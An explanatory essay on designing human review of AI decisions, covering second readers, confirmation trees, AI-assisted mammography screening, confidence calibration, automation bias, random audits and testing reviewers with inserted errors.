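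Adding a second reader can help or do harm, depending on whether both readers must agree to a change or either can make one alone. In the second row, the first reader wants to change about 25 decisions, 5 of them rightly. If a colleague with the same catch and false override rates must approve each change, and their mistakes are independent, the two correct 2.5 errors and add 0.4. That leaves about 8 errors, for little more than an hour's extra work. If instead two people each read everything and either can change a decision, about 42 errors remain.

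Many European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, and a discussion usually follows if either is suspicious, as *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* explains. This makes sense when a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary discussion. The discussion also removes many of the false alarms before a woman is called back for more tests.

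### Keeping the judgements separate

The colleague who must agree to a change is part of a design that Berger et al. call a hybrid confirmation tree. A person and a model judge the case without seeing each other's answer. If they agree, their answer becomes the decision; otherwise, a second person decides. The first person never sees the model's answer, unlike the doctors in the heart-sound study, who judged first but could change their minds after seeing it.

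Berger and colleagues tested the tree on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, including diagnoses of skin cancer, colonoscopy images, fake reviews and predictions of rearrest. They simulated the tree by pairing judgements that people had made without AI and calculating what it would have decided. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets than people who received the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points on average.

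The gain came entirely from cases where the AI was right:

| When the person and the AI disagreed | People given the AI's advice | Second person in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | 34% switched to its answer | 71% chose its answer |
| The AI was wrong | 80% kept their own answer | 47% rejected its answer |

People who had already made up their minds rarely changed them, which reduced accuracy when the AI was right and improved it when the AI was wrong. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so the tree was more accurate overall. But when the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice. A hospital might choose the tree to get more correct diagnoses, but probably shouldn't if it mainly wants people to catch the AI's mistakes.

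The tree can also make a good model worse. If each person is right with probability *p*, the model is right with probability *a*, and their mistakes are independent, the tree's accuracy is

*p*² + 2*ap*(1 − *p*),

the same as a majority vote among the three. This is higher than *a* only if *a* is below *p*²/(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²). Two people who are each right 80% of the time therefore improve on the model only if it is right less than about 94% of the time. If they are right 90% of the time, the limit is about 99%. People who are barely better than chance are no use as tiebreakers. On fake hotel reviews, which people judged correctly 51% of the time, the tree did worse than some versions of AI advice with explanations.

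*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on a related design used in German screening, where at least one radiologist used AI software to read the mammograms of 260,739 women. The radiologist read the images first. If they saw nothing suspicious but the software rated the examination highly suspicious, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious area. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of the cancers found in the group.

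So a human check can work when the person judges first and is alerted afterwards if the AI's result differs. It may have helped that the alerts were rare and marked a place on the image, so radiologists could look again instead of only weighing the software's assessment against their own. But they rejected 1,156 alerts, and finding out how many of those alerts were correct would require following the women until any missed cancers had time to appear.

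### Whether the uncertain cases are the wrong ones

The German software also labelled 59% of the examinations in this group "normal" before anyone read them. Radiologists still read them and sent 8,032 for discussion. They recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers, or about one for every 95 women recalled, compared with one for every seven across the whole group. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that if nobody had read the "normal" examinations, screening would still have found 16.7% more cancers than ordinary screening without AI, with 15% fewer recalls. When radiologists read everything, screening found 17.6% more cancers.

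The software's "normal" label may have made radiologists less careful. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with this label and 30 seconds on unlabelled ones. They found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 "normal" examinations, compared with 2.3 in the control group, where the software made the same assessment but didn't show it. The numbers are small, and because radiologists chose when to use the software, the two groups may have differed in other ways.

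The Swedish MASAI trial gives stronger evidence that a score can direct people's attention well. It sent the riskiest mammograms to two radiologists and the rest to one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports that screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers and ordinary screening found 73.8%, while both correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Both programmes used specialised software whose scores developers had tested on large numbers of mammograms.

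The confidence that a general-purpose model states in its answer is much less reliable. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight downloadable models whether single images from brain scans showed a tumour or other gross abnormality, and how confident they were. They looked for a confidence level above which a hospital could accept a model's answers, with the rest going to a doctor. For images from patients treated for brain tumours, no confidence level kept any model's error rate among accepted answers to 5%. With a 10% error limit, the best model could have handled 24% of the images and the others at most 2.5%. One medical model had an average confidence of 95% but missed more than half of the abnormalities.

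Testing only on healthy volunteers would have hidden this, because the two models that looked safest on them almost always answered "no" and were among those that missed the most tumours. These were fairly small models that were given one slice of a scan at a time, so the results don't apply directly to a hospital's scanning software, but they are a good reason to test any referral rule on the patients it will be used for.

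Larger models' confidence matches their accuracy more closely. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 medical exam questions. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 13 for the older GPT-4o. The gap also varied by subject, from 4 points for skin conditions to 14 for social and preventive medicine.

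A model's confidence can match its accuracy overall without helping people choose which cases to review. If a model reports 90% confidence on every question and gets 90% right, its confidence doesn't show reviewers which 10% are wrong. The ability to single out errors can affect staffing more than accuracy does. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

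Models that can decline to answer often don't when they should. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), annotators judged that a clinician would have held off answering 38 of 49 altered medical questions, for example to order more tests first. The model held off on only 5 of those 38.

In lending, "uncertain" can describe either whether the applicant will default or whether the bank should refuse the loan. Sargeant and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when the predicted chance of default is 50%. But suppose a bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 10%. By the entropy measure, an applicant with a 45% risk is much more uncertain than one with a 10% risk, even though the first is a clear refusal and the second could go either way. The bank should probably send human reviewers the cases near its cut-off, as well as those unlike anything in its data.

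Handing over a case can also change how the person decides it. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat patients who were short of breath because of pneumonia, heart failure, lung disease or some combination. When the AI's prediction was wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% after seeing the prediction. Replacing the wrong prediction with a message that the model was deferring to the clinician recovered part of the loss. But after seeing that message, clinicians more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment than they did without AI.

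Perhaps some participants took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, even though all had confirmed they understood that it didn't mean this. The experiment also gave the design an unusual advantage, because the researchers knew the diagnoses and could hide every wrong prediction. A hospital can't assume that doctors will do as well on referred cases as they do unaided, so it has to measure their catch rate with the referral message in place.

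### Random audits

In the staffing example, 3 of the 10 errors are among the 800 decisions that nobody reviews, and the model is confident about all of them. Only a random check would find such errors. If auditors examined 40 of the 800 each day, they would find one about once a week.

That is too slow to protect most of the people affected, and the EDPS points out that someone whose case isn't in the sample gets no benefit from it. An audit is better for finding out whether cases can safely go unreviewed. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that if an error rate of *q* is acceptable, auditors need about 3/*q* cases in a row without an error before skipping review. That is 300 cases for a rate of 1% and 3,000 for 0.1%. The rule works because 300 cases in a row would be error-free only about 5% of the time if the true rate were 1%. It assumes that auditors recognise every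 error they see, so passing this test doesn't rule out mistakes that experts share.

### Testing the reviewer

An organisation can measure a reviewer's catch rate by inserting known errors into their normal work. If the reviewer catches 30 of 60, the estimated catch rate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 37% to 63%. Halving the width of that interval requires inserting four times as many errors.

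Inserted errors don't measure false overrides, so the test also needs cases where the model is known to be right. If the reviewer wrongly changes 6 of 300 such cases, the measured false override rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 4%. With a catch rate of 50%, review removes as many errors as it adds at a model error rate of about 2% if the false override rate is 1%, and at about 7% if it is 4%.

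The organisation should log every override, with the reviewer's reason and the time spent, and later compare the decision with what happened to the patient or the loan. This shows how reviewers handle real errors, but outcomes take time to appear, and a refused loan has no repayment record to compare.

Many airports have long tested baggage screeners with threat image projection, which adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if they see something suspicious and learns immediately whether the threat was fictional. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.

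About 100 inserted threats per screener were enough to roughly separate better screeners from worse ones, as long as the images were difficult enough. At that point, 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. It took an average of 214 threats to reach 80%, which is advisable before sending someone for retraining. If a radiologist received one inserted error per working day, it would take about five months to reach the 70% level and ten to reach 80%.

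The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, and screeners found 79% of the items. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the inserted images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. But screeners detected a larger share of the inserted threats than of the real ones, perhaps because some of the inserted images look artificial. A hospital should likewise treat its catch rate for inserted errors as an upper estimate of how many real errors it catches. *Counting the Bandages* gives the same warning about defects planted in documents.

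Scores rose over the four years, which could mean that screeners improved or that they came to recognise the images. The airport's system didn't measure false alarms. Because every screener took the tests, the study can't show whether the tests made anyone more vigilant. The tests might do so, because people miss rare things more often and the tests make threats less rare.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, proposes tracking over time how often reviewers catch deliberately inserted faults, and comparing how often they override the model with its measured error rate. Something similar is possible in medicine, since Evans and colleagues inserted test mammograms into radiologists' normal work.

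### What these designs cost

Independent judgement uses more expert time. In the data from Berger and colleagues, 22% to 49% of cases needed a second person under the tree, depending on the task. For a clinic with one doctor per case, that is a lot of extra work. A screening programme that already has two radiologists read everything could save time by having the second read only the disputed images. Berger and colleagues suggest keeping the most experienced people for that role.

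Waiting for a second reviewer delays decisions for people whose cases are disputed or uncertain. A loan applicant can usually tolerate another day's wait, but a patient with a suspected stroke may not be able to wait for a second radiologist. A hospital could start with whichever treatment is safer to reverse, or pay more to keep a second radiologist on call.

An inserted error can also harm a patient if it isn't removed in time. Airport screeners are tested with fictional guns added to an image, so missing one doesn't let a real gun onto the plane. But if a hospital inserts a wrong dose into a real prescription, its software must withdraw the dose if the doctor approves it. Suppose the hospital inserts five errors a day, doctors miss half, and the withdrawal fails once in 1,000 times. One inserted error would then reach a patient about every 400 days. Using invented patients would remove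 most of that risk, since no one would collect the drug, but doctors might learn to recognise these patients.

### Checks that exist only on paper

Abulibdeh (2026) argues in *Who's really in the loop?* that review of medical AI often turns into cursory approval because of time pressure, automation bias and institutional limits. Records can show some signs of this, such as review times too short for anyone to have opened the file, like the 1.2 seconds Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on each claim. A short time does not necessarily mean a cursory review, since 16 seconds may be enough for an expert to recognise an obviously healthy mammogram.

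Near-total approval is another sign that a human check may not be working. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers accepted its assessment 95% of the time. This could mean that officers rarely thought about the assessments, or that the assessments were usually right.

A low override rate alone can't distinguish between those explanations. Imagine three reviewers who each check 1,000 decisions, 10 of them wrong:

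| Reviewer | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Changes exactly the 10 wrong decisions | 1% | 0 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 10 |
| Changes 10 decisions at random | 1% | about 20 |

The best and worst of the three reviewers have the same override rate, and the one who never overrides the model ranks between them. In a small sample, a reviewer with no overrides may still be doing the job properly, because there is about a 37% chance that 100 of this model's decisions contain no errors. A manager who inserted 20 known errors would expect the best reviewer to catch all of them and the other two to catch almost none.
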